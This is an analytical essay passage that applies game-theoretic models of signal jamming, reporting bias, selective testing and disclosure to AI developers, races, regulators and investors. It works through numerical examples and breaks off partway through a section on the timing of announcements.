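Suppose each firm has costs of 10 in each of two periods. Two firms sharing the market each take in 8 if the market is small and 12 if it is large, so a small market can't support both. A firm on its own takes in *M* times as much. In a large market, the incumbent can hold its first-period revenue down to the small-market level. In a small market, it can cut its revenue by a quarter, to a level that Rasmusen assumes is impossible in a large market. The rival sees the first-period revenue, then decides whether to enter for the second period.

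Let *M* be 2. In a large market, an incumbent that hides nothing makes a profit of 14, then shares the market and makes 2, for a total of 16. If it hides the market's size and the rival stays out, the incumbent makes 6, then 14, for a total of 20. The rival would lose 2 by entering a small market and gain 2 by entering a large one, so it stays out if it thinks a small market is at least as likely as a large one.

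If the rival starts out 60% sure that the market is small, an incumbent in a large market always hides the market's size. The rival then sees the same revenue whether the market is large or small, so it learns nothing and stays out because of what it already believed. In this pooling equilibrium, an incumbent in a small market has no reason to show that its market is small, because the rival stays out anyway. Rasmusen argues that this makes the equilibrium unusually stable.

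If the rival started out only 30% sure that the market was small, neither firm could follow a fixed rule. If the incumbent always hid large markets, the rival would enter even after seeing low revenue. If the incumbent never hid them, the rival would trust low revenue, and hiding them would become profitable. In the resulting mixed equilibrium, the incumbent hides a large market about 43% of the time, and the rival enters a third of the time after seeing low revenue. Unlike in the Fudenberg and Tirole example, the rival now makes mistakes, staying out of some large markets and entering some small ones.

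When *M* rises to 3, being alone is worth so much that an incumbent in a small market accepts the extra cut in revenue to prove that the market is small. It earns 22 over the two periods this way, compared with 20 if it left the rival uncertain. The table compares the incumbent's average profit in each case with what it would earn if the rival could observe the market directly.

| Value of *M* | Rival's prior belief that the market is small | What the incumbent does | What the rival learns | Change in the incumbent's profit |
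|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 60% | Hides nothing | The market's size | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | Always hides a large market | Nothing | +1.6 |
| 2 | 30% | Hides a large market 43% of the time | Something, with mistakes | −0.8 |
| 3 | 30% | Proves that a small market is small | The market's size | −1.8 |

The incumbent gains from being able to mislead the rival only if the rival was already pessimistic. Otherwise the rival's suspicion costs the incumbent money, either because the rival enters by mistake or because the incumbent pays to prove the truth. Rasmusen applies this to the first firm to open up a new market, which has more reason to take the risk if it expects to hide its success reliably and less if it expects a suspicious rival.

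Rasmusen's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the incumbent can prove that a market is small. If it can't, the separating equilibrium disappears, and the incumbent keeps jamming even when *M* is very high. The second is that the rival won't pay to find out the market's size. Rasmusen thinks this is reasonable for small markets, such as a town with one doctor, but it looks weak for AI, a large market with rich competitors.

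### What a rival AI developer could misread

None of these models was about AI, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. A developer deciding whether to pursue a line of research can look at its competitors' papers, test scores, prices, hires and dropped projects. It also has the results of its own early experiments and sales.

Fudenberg and Tirole's model most closely fits a developer that judges itself by its own results. Suppose a small company starts selling an AI tool that finds security flaws in software. A larger developer secretly offers discounts to the customers that the small company approaches, which weakens the small company's sales. If the small company expects the discounts, it can allow for them when interpreting its sales, but it still loses the income. A company with little money might decide not to enter the market.

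Rasmusen's model fits a developer that knows more than its rivals about a research method. Suppose a new way of training models works very well. The developer could publish a middling result from a small or badly tuned experiment, which a poor method would also give. Or it could report that the method produces models that are hard to control and leave out a cheap safeguard it found later, so that the method looks too expensive to make safe. In both cases the developer spreads a belief that might keep rivals away, and the hidden action is what it did or left out in its experiments.

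How well a misleading paper works depends on how hard it is for a rival to check. If a rival can repeat the experiment in a week, the paper delays it by a week. If repeating it takes months of computing time, a rival that believes the method is probably poor may not try. A developer that honestly gives up on a method, however, may have no convincing way to show that the method is bad. Releasing the full records of its experiments might help, but a rival could suspect the developer of running them badly on purpose.

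AI differs from these markets in two other ways. First, competing developers all publish results and read one another's, so each may be distorting what the others learn, as in the market that Mirman and colleagues study. Second, a dangerous AI model could harm everybody, including its developer's competitors. An incumbent in the older economic models wants its rival to leave only so that it can have the market to itself, but an AI developer may also want its rival to slow down because it fears an accident. The rival can't easily tell which motive is behind a warning.

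### Warnings that a rival suspects

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, deals directly with this problem. In it, two competing AI labs each have a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for an expensive safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Evidence of danger won't persuade the labs to act together if each suspects the other of exaggerating the risk.

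The paper's first result is what it calls a hysteresis trap. Labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

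An example, which is not from the paper, shows how selective disclosure could have this effect. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. The developer's detection system gives a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the developer always passes on what the system found, a warning raises the rival's estimate to 69%. Now suppose that half the time the system finds nothing, the developer picks an alarming result from its other tests and publishes that as a warning. The rival can't tell which warnings came from the system, so a warning raises its estimate only to 30%. If the rival won't pay for a safety project unless the danger is more likely than not, it will now ignore every warning, including the true ones.

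The rival can't correct for this distortion by adding back a fixed amount, as it could with the $6,000 cut. Verification would help because the rival could check the warning before acting on it, and the developer would have less reason to exaggerate if it expected the rival to find out soon. The same reasoning suggests that a developer with a long lead will have the most trouble convincing others of a danger that only it can see, even when it is telling the truth.

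### Racing out of sight

Forty years after the signal-jamming paper, Drew Fudenberg again modeled competing firms, this time AI developers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called in September 2026 for the AI industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

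Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Its profit grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's technology improves. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can rise as the gap widens.

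The paper compares racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind tries to catch up, while the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety knowledge and waits for its rival or safety knowledge to draw level. Once both firms are level with safety knowledge, they advance at the same rate as it does. When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. When risk is high, only pacing is. At intermediate levels both are, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

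For the firms to prefer pacing together to racing together, the risk from racing has to outweigh the profit they give up. Write *b* for the rate at which profits grow when both firms go at full speed, and *g* for the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If both firms start level with safety knowledge, pacing together pays them better when the effective yearly hazard from racing, which sums up the changing risk in one figure, is more than

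(1 − *g*) × *b*

If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety advances at 40% of full speed, the threshold is 6% a year. This condition concerns what is good for the two firms together, so one firm might still gain by racing while the other paced.

In the basic model, each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal technology stays hidden until the firm releases it, after a fixed delay. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that stops pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the example, a firm that secretly raced for two months while its rival paced would gain the equivalent of 1.2 months of full-speed work. With a six-month delay, it would gain 3.6 months.

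Hiding progress isn't signal jamming in itself, but a developer could use jamming to lengthen the delay, for instance by releasing a weakened model so that rivals underestimate the one it keeps inside the company. The paper treats the delay as fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer that chooses how long to stay hidden. It also assumes that both firms know how large the risk is. If they had to learn about the risk from each other's tests, a firm that wanted joint pacing would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and one that wanted to race freely would have a reason to play it down.

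Seeing a rival's actions sooner doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that aren't sure whether their rival is rational. If they trust each other's rationality very little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust it a great deal, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to stop first. If both firms reason this way, the equilibrium in which they stop early breaks down. It returns only when detection is fast enough to make stopping self-enforcing.

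Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers complete openness. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on the share of effort going into research. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without such a rule, because none of them could get ahead. Safety audits don't slow the labs in this model, since each still gains as much from going faster. For openness to slow them, labs would have to publish how to build powerful models as well as how dangerous the models are, giving away their main commercial advantage.

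Accurate knowledge of who is ahead can be dangerous. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, start from an earlier model in which competitors trade safety for speed and the best performer always wins. In that model, if competitors are hostile enough, learning more about one another's abilities raises the risk of disaster. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, making abilities public is usually safer. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, which reduces the risk by more than close competitors raise it by cutting corners on safety.

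A developer that secretly inflates its test scores could therefore either ease or intensify a race. A rival that thought it was level might give up, while one that thought it was comfortably ahead might start cutting corners.

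## When motives are unknown, a suspicious audience loses information

Fudenberg and Tirole's entrant can add the hidden $6,000 back to its profit because it knows what its exit is worth to the incumbent. Outsiders seldom know this much about an AI developer. They may not know whether it is about to raise money, how much its managers want it to look cautious, or how easily its testers can shift a score. A regulator can still work out how far the average developer would shift its scores, but the one it is assessing may have shifted them much further, or in the opposite direction.

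Two accounting researchers, Fischer and Verrecchia, modelled this problem in 2000, and Nguyen (2015) works through their model step by step in *Reporting Bias*. A manager sees her company's earnings and reports a figure to investors, who use it to price the shares. She can overstate or understate the earnings, at a cost that rises with the square of the misstatement. Only she knows how much a higher share price is worth to her, and she may even want a lower one, perhaps because she is about to buy shares. Investors know the average of this value across managers and how widely it varies. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain, investors who don't know a manager's incentives precisely can't remove the bias from her report, so it acts as extra noise.

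### A reward that only the developer knows

In the baseline example, everybody estimated a model's danger at 10 points with a variance of 4, the noise had a variance of 1, and a push of size *a* lowered the developer's payoff by *a*²/2. The developer gained exactly 1 for each point in its audience's estimate, and everybody knew this. Suppose instead that this reward follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and that only the developer knows its own figure. The reward then has a 31% chance of being negative, in which case the developer wants its model to look safe.

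A developer with a reward of *x* gains *wx* from each point of push, so it pushes by *wx*. The audience subtracts the average push, which is *w*. The remainder, *w*(*x* − 1), differs from one developer to the next with a variance of 4*w*², and the audience can't separate it from noise. The right weight on the score is therefore

*w* = 4 / (4 + 1 + 4*w*²)

which rearranges to 4*w*³ + 5*w* = 4. The weight appears on both sides because the developer pushes harder when the audience pays more attention to the score. The only solution is about 0.61, down from 0.8 when the audience knew the reward. The posterior variance is 4(1 − *w*), or about 1.54, nearly twice the earlier 0.8.

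For each of the three developers in the table, danger and noise add up to 12. An audience that knew each developer's reward would have made the same estimate, 11.6, in all three cases.

| Developer's reward per point | Push | Published score | Audience's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.84 | 13.84 | 11.98 |
| 1 | +0.61 | 12.61 | 11.23 |
| −1 | −0.61 | 11.39 | 10.47 |

The audience overestimates the danger when a developer is unusually keen to alarm and underestimates it when a developer wants to reassure. These errors cancel out across all developers, so the audience's belief is still right on average, but this does little to help a regulator who has only one model to judge.

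More uncertainty about the reward makes the score less useful, so the audience gives it less weight. The developer then gains less from moving the score, which makes the average push smaller. With a mean reward of 1, the average push equals the weight the audience gives the score.

| Standard deviation of the reward | Weight on the score, and average push | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everybody knows the reward) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
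| 1 | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| 2 (the example) | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.12 |

A researcher who measured only the average distortion would find it shrinking as the scores became less informative.

The audience also loses information when distortion becomes easier. If pushing took half as much effort, the weight would drop to 0.47 and the posterior variance would rise to 2.12, exactly as if the rewards had become twice as spread out. In the baseline model, easier pushing would have led the developer to waste more effort, but the audience would have lost no information. A regulator that doesn't know the developer's motives therefore has a reason to prefer tests that are hard to manipulate, even if it is very good at correcting for the average developer.

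In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, the manager sees the true earnings before she decides how far to misstate them. The size of her misstatement doesn't depend on those earnings, because each extra dollar she reports moves the share price by the same amount whether they were good or bad. Similarly, the developer in the example would choose the same push before or after seeing its raw score.

Secrecy can also become profitable. In the baseline model, the developer lost 0.32 by pushing, because the audience took off everything it had added. When only the developer knows its reward, the average gain from being able to push, compared with being unable to, is

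*w*² × (variance of the reward − square of its mean) / 2

With a variance of 4 and a mean of 1, this comes to about +0.57. The audience subtracts the average push, so a developer with an unusually strong motive keeps part of what it added. Developers with a reward between 0 and 2 still lose, but the other 62% or so gain. Unlike the developer in the baseline model, the average developer here would rather keep an inspector out, while the regulator has much more to learn from one.

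### Precautions that mix fear with display

Precautions raise the same difficulty, which Frankel and Kartik's model of muddled information describes well. Here, a developer's natural action is the precaution it would take if nobody drew conclusions from it, and its gaming ability is how easily it can go beyond that. In the simplest version of the model, a developer that can exaggerate easily behaves the same way as one that gains a lot from exaggerating, so gaming ability can stand for skill, money, motive or a lack of scruples.

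Suppose two developers each restrict a new model to selected customers for six months. The first is worried about its model and would have restricted it for five months even if nobody were watching. It gains little from looking worried, so it adds only one month for show. The second would have restricted its model for one month, but adds five because it wants investors to believe the model is dangerously powerful. Outsiders see the same precaution from both. If the extra months are proportional to the value of looking worried, halving that value shortens the restrictions to 5.5 months for the first developer and 3.5 for the second, and doubling it lengthens them to 7 and 11 months.

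| Value of looking worried | First developer waits | Second developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 5.5 months | 3.5 months |
| As in the example | 6 months | 6 months |
| Twice as much | 7 months | 11 months |

A developer with more to fear keeps its release restricted for longer than one with less to fear when little depends on appearances, so outsiders can learn something from the length of the restriction. The same developer lifts the restriction sooner than the other if a great deal depends on appearances. The model predicts that a restricted release reveals less about danger as more money or political influence depends on how people interpret it. A later section covers actual restricted releases.

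The second developer's sacrifice is real, since it gives up five months of wider sales. Frankel and Kartik (2022) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that an action requiring a sacrifice can reveal a trait completely if parties differ only in that trait and those with more of it sacrifice less by acting. Under those conditions, a restricted release would be a costly signal of danger. The signal becomes unreliable when developers also differ in how much they gain from appearing worried. Evidence that a restriction cost a developer a lot of money then rules out an empty gesture but doesn't show that the developer was afraid.

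A restricted release can also support two different conclusions. Investors may decide that the model is powerful, while a regulator may decide that the developer is careful and needs less supervision. The first conclusion is alarming and the second is reassuring, so an outsider who suspects that a precaution is partly for show doesn't know which way to correct for it.

Muddling is less of a problem when the ability to game a signal is itself worth knowing about. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test, either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which suggests that rich students had prepared for it. The entrance exam scores still predicted university performance better than the low-stakes scores did, although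 the theory of muddled information implies that they should be worse evidence of natural ability.

Frankel and Kartik allow for this possibility, noting that the ability to study for a test may also help a student in later classes. Similarly, a developer that is very good at drawing out its model's abilities may push up the score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, but in doing so it may reveal what a skilled attacker could achieve. The argument doesn't extend to the second developer's extra five months, because a regulator can't learn anything about what the model can do from that developer's appetite for publicity.

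### A score that regulators and investors both read

Adding observers can leave the existing ones less informed because it changes what the developer stands to gain. Suppose at first only a regulator sees the score, and everybody knows that the developer gains 1 for each point by which the regulator lowers its estimate of the danger. As in the baseline model, the regulator adds 0.8 back to the score, and its posterior variance is 0.8.

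The developer then starts to publish its scores, and investors read them. Each point of danger that investors believe in is worth 2 to the developer on average, with a variance of 4, and only the developer knows the exact figure. Its overall reward now has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, as in the example at the start of this section. If the regulator and investors form the same estimate, the regulator has to subtract 0.61 from the score instead of adding 0.8, and its posterior variance rises to 1.54. The test is the same as before, but the regulator's estimate has lost almost half of its precision because investors can also see the score.

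The regulator loses information because it doesn't know how much the developer values investors' beliefs. If everybody knew that this value was exactly 1 per point, the developer's two motives would cancel and it would leave the score alone. The regulator would then lose no information, and the developer would avoid the cost of pushing the score.

*Deceiving Two Masters*, by Feller and Schäfer, models a manager who manipulates financial reports to impress future employers. Investors use the same reports to value the company. When they are uncertain about the manager's incentives, his manipulation makes the reports less useful to them.

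A regulator could ask for scores in confidence, which would weaken the developer's motive to inflate them to impress investors. Some of the motive would remain because investors would still look for clues in the regulator's decision, and the public would learn nothing. The regulator could also try to find out more about the motive by asking, for example, about planned funding rounds or bonuses that depend on a launch. Some evidence suggests this helps. After US companies had to start disclosing more about their managers' pay in 2006, share prices responded more strongly to their earnings reports than to those of companies the new rules did not yet cover. The change was largest among profitable companies. The stronger response fits Fischer and Verrecchia's prediction that investors give a report more weight when they know what its author wants.

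### Decisions that teach less than their results

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, describes how visible decisions can become uninformative even when nobody wants to change beliefs about the danger itself. In his model, each expert wants to look competent, has private evidence about the state of the world, and must choose between two actions. Able experts have better evidence than weak ones, but no expert knows which kind he is. Prat asks whether an employer should see what an expert chose, or only whether the choice turned out to be right.

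His numerical example can be applied to a safety team that advises a developer whether to restrict a model. Half of all teams are able, and half of all models are dangerous. A weak team's evidence is no better than a coin toss. An able team always recognises a dangerous model, but its evidence about a safe one is also a coin toss. A team that finds evidence of danger therefore has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for a team that finds evidence of safety.

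Suppose outsiders see the team's advice and later find out whether the model was dangerous. If teams followed their evidence, a team with evidence of safety could only gain by advising a restriction anyway, because it would look better if the model turned out to be dangerous and no worse if it turned out to be safe. So there is no equilibrium in which teams follow their evidence. Instead, they all give the same advice, most naturally to restrict, and are right half the time. Outsiders learn nothing from the advice about the model or the team. If outsiders find out only whether the advice was right, each team does best by following its evidence. The advice is then right five times out of eight, and outsiders also learn something about which teams are able.

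This depends on able teams being much better at spotting danger than at confirming safety. If an able team could correctly clear at least 75% of safe models, teams would follow their evidence even when outsiders saw their advice, and seeing the advice would help outsiders judge the teams. Some AI tests may have this imbalance, because a successful attack shows that a model can carry one out, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't.

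Prat also found that observers can safely see more of the decisions when they are more likely to see the consequences, since only the fear of being proved wrong stops experts from conforming. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because outcomes often don't show whether a release decision was right. Nobody finds out whether a restriction was necessary if the developer never releases the model more widely, and a developer that releases a model freely without anything terrible happening may have been right about the danger or merely lucky. Nobody can hide the decision instead, because it affects customers directly.

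Prat's result is more useful for advice given before a decision. He suggests that organisations should not reveal an action before its consequences are visible. He notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. Observers find this restraint hard to maintain. In Prat's model, an employer most wants to promise not to look in the cases where it would learn most by looking after the expert has acted.

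A regulator might treat a log of test set-ups differently from a safety team's early opinions. The log shows how the developer arrived at its score, so the regulator can correct for what the developer did to influence it. But testers who know that outsiders will read their first impressions may start writing whatever sounds competent.

### Promising to react less

Frankel and Kartik's 2022 paper offers a remedy for an audience that can't discover the sender's motive. The audience should commit beforehand to giving the signal less weight than it will seem to deserve once it arrives. A sender that expects a weaker reaction distorts less, so the signal becomes more informative.

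In the example, suppose the regulator announces a weight *w* and keeps to it. Developers push by *wx*, the regulator subtracts the average push, and its mean squared error (the average of its squared mistakes) is

4(1 − *w*)² + *w*² + 4*w*⁴

The first term is the error from reacting too little to real danger, the second is the error from noise, and the third is the error from the unpredictable part of the push. The total is 1.54 at the equilibrium weight of 0.61. Its minimum is about 1.48, at a weight of about 0.54.

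Frankel and Kartik explain why a slightly lower weight always helps. The equilibrium weight is the best response to the push that developers actually make, so moving slightly away from it does the regulator almost no harm. The lower weight also makes developers push less, and for a small enough change this benefit outweighs the harm. A weight of zero would stop the push altogether, but then the regulator would be ignoring the test. When motive and danger are unrelated, the best committed weight is at least about 79% of the equilibrium weight.

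The gain here is a reduction of about 4% in mean squared error, which shrinks the regulator's typical mistake only from 1.24 points to 1.22. Other measures would help the regulator far more.

| What the regulator does | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Gives the score the weight it seems to deserve | 1.54 |
| Commits to a weight of 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Finds out the developer's reward | 0.80 |
| Adds an equally noisy test that the developer can't influence | 0.52 |

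Commitment can achieve much more in special cases. If the parties with the least of the trait inflate their scores the most, their scores can look like everybody else's. Frankel and Kartik show that, for some parameter values, the equilibrium is then hardly better than ignoring the data, while a committed rule gets close to the right answer every time. This might apply to developers of weak models if they had the most to gain from making their models sound dangerous, but nobody has measured whether they do.

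A regulator would struggle to keep even the modest promise in the example. Once developers push less, the score is more reliable than it was in equilibrium, and the best weight on it rises to 0.65. The regulator could then cut its error from 1.48 to 1.41 by breaking its promise. If it kept the promise, critics would correctly point out that it was ignoring evidence of danger. But if developers expect it to break the promise, they push as much as before, and the error returns to 1.54.

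Competition makes restraint even harder. Frankel and Kartik observe that a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks. Similarly, an investor who deliberately underreacted to evaluation scores would lose money to one who didn't. A regulator can commit only itself to underreacting, so when most of the developer's motive comes from investors, the regulator's promise will hardly change that motive.

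The advice may also be wrong for a regulator that wants more from developers than accurate information. If a stronger reaction encourages developers to take precautions that reduce harm, Frankel and Kartik's reasoning favours a higher weight, even though the precautions then reveal less about what the developer believes. A regulator might accept a five-month restriction made for show if it kept a dangerous model away from criminals.

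A regulator may find it easier to avoid receiving detailed results than to promise to ignore them. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies a decision-maker who learns more from an informed party by limiting what she can observe. In a large class of games where she has two options, such as permitting or refusing a release, this works as well as fully committing to how she will act. A regulator could, for example, have an independent laboratory receive the full scores and pass on only a broad grade. The grades would need careful design, because a pass mark can give developers near it a stronger reason to distort their scores.

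## Models of selective testing and timed announcements

In the examples so far, the developer pushed a test's score up or down. A developer can also mislead people without changing any score, by running a test many times and publishing only the most extreme result. This is the simplest form of selective red-teaming. An early version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) calls its account of such selection a signal-jamming model and compares the hidden number of tests to the hidden effort of Holmström's manager.

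### The most extreme of many results

As before, everyone estimates a model's danger at 10 points with a variance of 4, and each test has normal noise with a variance of 1. The developer wants the model to look dangerous, so it runs several tests and publishes the highest score.

| Number of tests | Average amount by which the highest score exceeds the true danger | Variance of the noise in the highest score |
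|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.28 |

If the audience knows that the developer ran ten tests and published only the highest score, it subtracts 1.54 from that score to correct for the selection. The corrected score is better evidence than a single ordinary test, because the highest of ten scores varies less between batches than a single score does. With the best fixed weight on the score, the audience's posterior variance is about 0.32, compared with 0.8 after one test and 0.10 if the developer published all ten results.

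A developer that wants its model to look safe publishes its lowest score. The lowest of ten scores is 1.54 points too low on average, and an informed audience adds this back. Since normal noise is symmetric, the audience learns as much from the lowest score as it would from the highest.

An audience that has to guess the number of tests is worse off. Suppose half of developers run one test, half run twenty and publish the highest score, and the audience cannot tell which is which. The average excess is 0.93, but subtracting 0.93 from every score makes the first group's models look too dangerous and the second group's too safe. The remaining error has a variance of 1.51, so the published score is worse evidence than one honest test. If the audience is unsure only whether the developer ran ten tests or twenty, the variance is just 0.34, because the excess grows slowly as tests accumulate. It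 is therefore much more important for a regulator to know whether a developer selected its result than to know exactly how many tests it ran.

The regulator also needs to know whether the developer favored high or low scores. If every developer runs ten tests, and half publish their highest score while the other half publish their lowest, published scores are right on average. But the variance of the error is 2.71, and no fixed correction reduces it.

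Like Holmström's manager, this developer ends up doing what the audience expects, even though it doesn't benefit on average. Suppose it gains 1 for each point in the audience's estimate, and each test costs 0.05. If the audience expects nine tests, the ninth is worth about 0.056 to the developer and a tenth would be worth about 0.049, so it runs nine. Running only one would save 0.40, but the audience would still correct for nine, and its estimate would fall by 1.36. On average the developer gains nothing from the eight extra tests. Unlike a push, they do help the audience, reducing its posterior variance from 0.8 to about 0.33.

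### When selected evidence helps the audience

The extra tests helped the audience because the noise was normally distributed. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in the published version of the paper, work out when the highest of several results is better evidence than one chosen at random. The answer depends on the upper tail of the noise, meaning how often luck produces very high scores, because selection moves the published score into that tail. When the tail is thin, the highest scores bunch together, and the audience learns more from them than when a thick tail spreads them out.

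The Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, separates the kinds of noise for which more tests help the audience from those for which they harm it. With Gumbel noise, running *n* tests raises the highest score by the logarithm of *n* and leaves the spread unchanged. An audience that knows *n* therefore learns exactly what it would have learned from one test, and the developer has wasted what it spent on the others. In general, if *F* is the probability that the noise falls below a given level, more tests help the audience when the logarithm of −log *F* curves downwards, as it does for normal noise. They harm the audience when it curves upwards, as it does for exponential noise, which never lowers a score and occasionally raises it a lot.

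The table applies this to a regulator that has to distinguish safe models, which have a true danger of 10, from dangerous ones, which have a true danger of 11. Both kinds of noise have a variance of 1. In each case the regulator knows how the developer selected the score, and sets its cutoff so that it wrongly restricts 16% of safe models.

| Noise | Dangerous models missed, one test | Highest of ten | Lowest of ten |
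|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| Exponential | 57% | 62% | 0% |

With exponential noise, luck barely affects the lowest of ten scores, so the regulator misses nothing. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, in general, publishing the highest result and publishing the lowest can both help an informed audience but can't both harm it.

Tests of dangerous abilities may have the opposite kind of noise, since accidental failures are more common than accidental successes. The highest score would then be very informative and the lowest much less so, which is unfortunate if developers mostly want to use low scores to reassure. This is an inference from the mathematics, and a regulator would struggle to confirm it for a particular test. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a very large number of tests reveals the truth completely if the noise has a tail only slightly thinner than the exponential,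 but never does if the noise is exponential. A dozen results would be too few to tell which of these tails a test has.

Some forms of selection make scores less informative even when the noise is normally distributed. A developer might repeat a test until the score falls below a limit of 10 and publish that score. On average, a model with a true danger of 10 would get a published score of 9.20, and one with a true danger of 11 would get 9.47. The one-point difference in true danger shrinks to about a quarter of a point in the published scores. The first model needs two attempts on average and the second more than six, so a regulator would learn more from the number of attempts than from the score.

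These results assume that the audience expects selection. An audience that doesn't may still benefit by luck if it was already too reluctant to accept claims. But as the number of hidden tests grows, such an audience eventually accepts every claim, and could do at least as well by ignoring the evidence.

A developer doesn't always benefit from being able to select which result to report. In the 2018 version, an evaluator accepts or rejects based on one result with normal noise. If the evaluator leans towards rejection, the sender gains from being able to pick the better of two results, even though the evaluator knows about the selection. If the evaluator leans towards acceptance, the sender loses, because better evidence mainly gives the evaluator more chances to reject. So a developer facing a lenient regulator might prefer a rule against selection.

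### When the strongest result is the right one to publish

Publishing the highest score is also sound practice when a test is meant to find an upper bound on danger. An attacker who gets hold of a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. If a developer tries ten sets of tools and instructions and one lets the model carry out a network attack, the average score would badly understate what an attacker could do.

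This argument works when the scores differ because some set-ups are better than others, but not when they differ through luck. In the first table the differences are luck, and the highest of ten scores exaggerates the danger by 1.54 points. A developer can separate the two causes by running its best set-up again and publishing the new score whatever it is. The new score will on average equal the true danger if the first was high through luck, but most of the gain will remain if the set-up really was better.

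Even a repeated result shows only the most that the developer could elicit, so the true upper bound may be higher. A regulator might add a margin for untried approaches, while a sceptical investor might discount the score because the developer selected its best result. Outsiders can't tell from the score alone whether the developer published that result out of caution or to impress people, but they can repeat the test if the set-up is published.

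### Hidden tests that a regulator may prefer

Herresthal (2022) shows in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that requiring a developer to publish every test can backfire, because the developer may stop testing. In the model, a developer can test a product at no cost until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to keep it on the market. Both want to withdraw a product they know to be dangerous, but the regulator demands more confidence in its safety than the developer does.

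Suppose an AI model on the market has an 80% chance of being safe. The regulator will withdraw it if that chance falls below 70%, while the developer would keep selling it at anything above 30%. The developer can test for a year. If the model is safe, proof of safety arrives at an average rate of two a year. If it is dangerous, proof of danger arrives at an average rate of one a year. Since safe models tend to get their proof sooner, everybody grows less confident that the model is safe as time passes without a result. After a year without one, the chance that it is safe is about 60%.

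If the regulator can watch the tests, the developer stops after about six and a half months without a result, just as the regulator's confidence reaches 70%. More testing might uncover a danger that the developer itself would want to know about, but it is more likely to produce no result and leave the developer without a product it still wants to sell.

If the tests are hidden, the developer can safely keep testing all year. It reports proof of danger if it finds any and otherwise stays silent. When the developer is silent, the regulator infers that it found no proof and that the model is about 92% likely to be safe, so the regulator lets it keep selling.

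| | Regulator sees the tests | Developer hides the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent testing if no proof arrives | 6.5 months | 12 months |
| Dangerous models withdrawn | 42% | 63% |
| Safe models kept on the market | 100% | 100% |

Both sides prefer hidden testing here only because their standards are far apart. If the developer's own limit were 50%, it would test for the full year even with the regulator watching, and the regulator would then withdraw every model without a proof of safety. Hiding the tests would only let the developer conceal the doubtful cases. Herresthal therefore expects a compulsory register of tests to improve decisions when the two sides nearly agree and to hurt both when they are far apart, provided the regulator initially leaned towards keeping the product. Herresthal wrote the argument with drug trials in mind.

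The benefit of hidden testing also disappears if the developer would sell a model that it knew to be dangerous. It would then have no reason to look for danger in private, and the regulator would be right to infer nothing from its silence. Even if the developer would withhold such a model, the benefit depends on a shared understanding of what silence means, because hidden testing has a second equilibrium in which the regulator treats silence as bad news and the outcome is the same as with visible tests.

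Random inspection may work better than always or never inspecting. Herresthal gives a formula for the best probability that the regulator sees the full record at the deadline, which is about 24% in the example. At that probability, the developer has just enough privacy to keep testing for the whole year, and the regulator catches about a quarter of the doubtful cases.

A developer may be able to choose what a test can reveal as well as how long to run it. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) studies a sender who designs a test that sometimes produces no evidence, and who can hide a result by claiming that the test produced none. When the test seldom produces evidence, she chooses one that reveals only whether quality is above or below a threshold. As the test produces evidence more often, the threshold steadily rises or steadily falls, depending on whether the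 receiver can see how she is testing. A developer could therefore prefer pass-or-fail danger thresholds because it is free to withhold results, even if nobody is tampering with the scores.

### What the date of an announcement conveys

A developer that has decided what to publish can still choose when. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is dangerous, shortly before a government votes on new rules. Half of such alarms are false. Each week, outside scrutiny has a 10% chance of refuting a false alarm, and it never refutes a true one. The probability that an alarm still standing after *t* weeks is true is

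1/(1 + 0.9^*t*)

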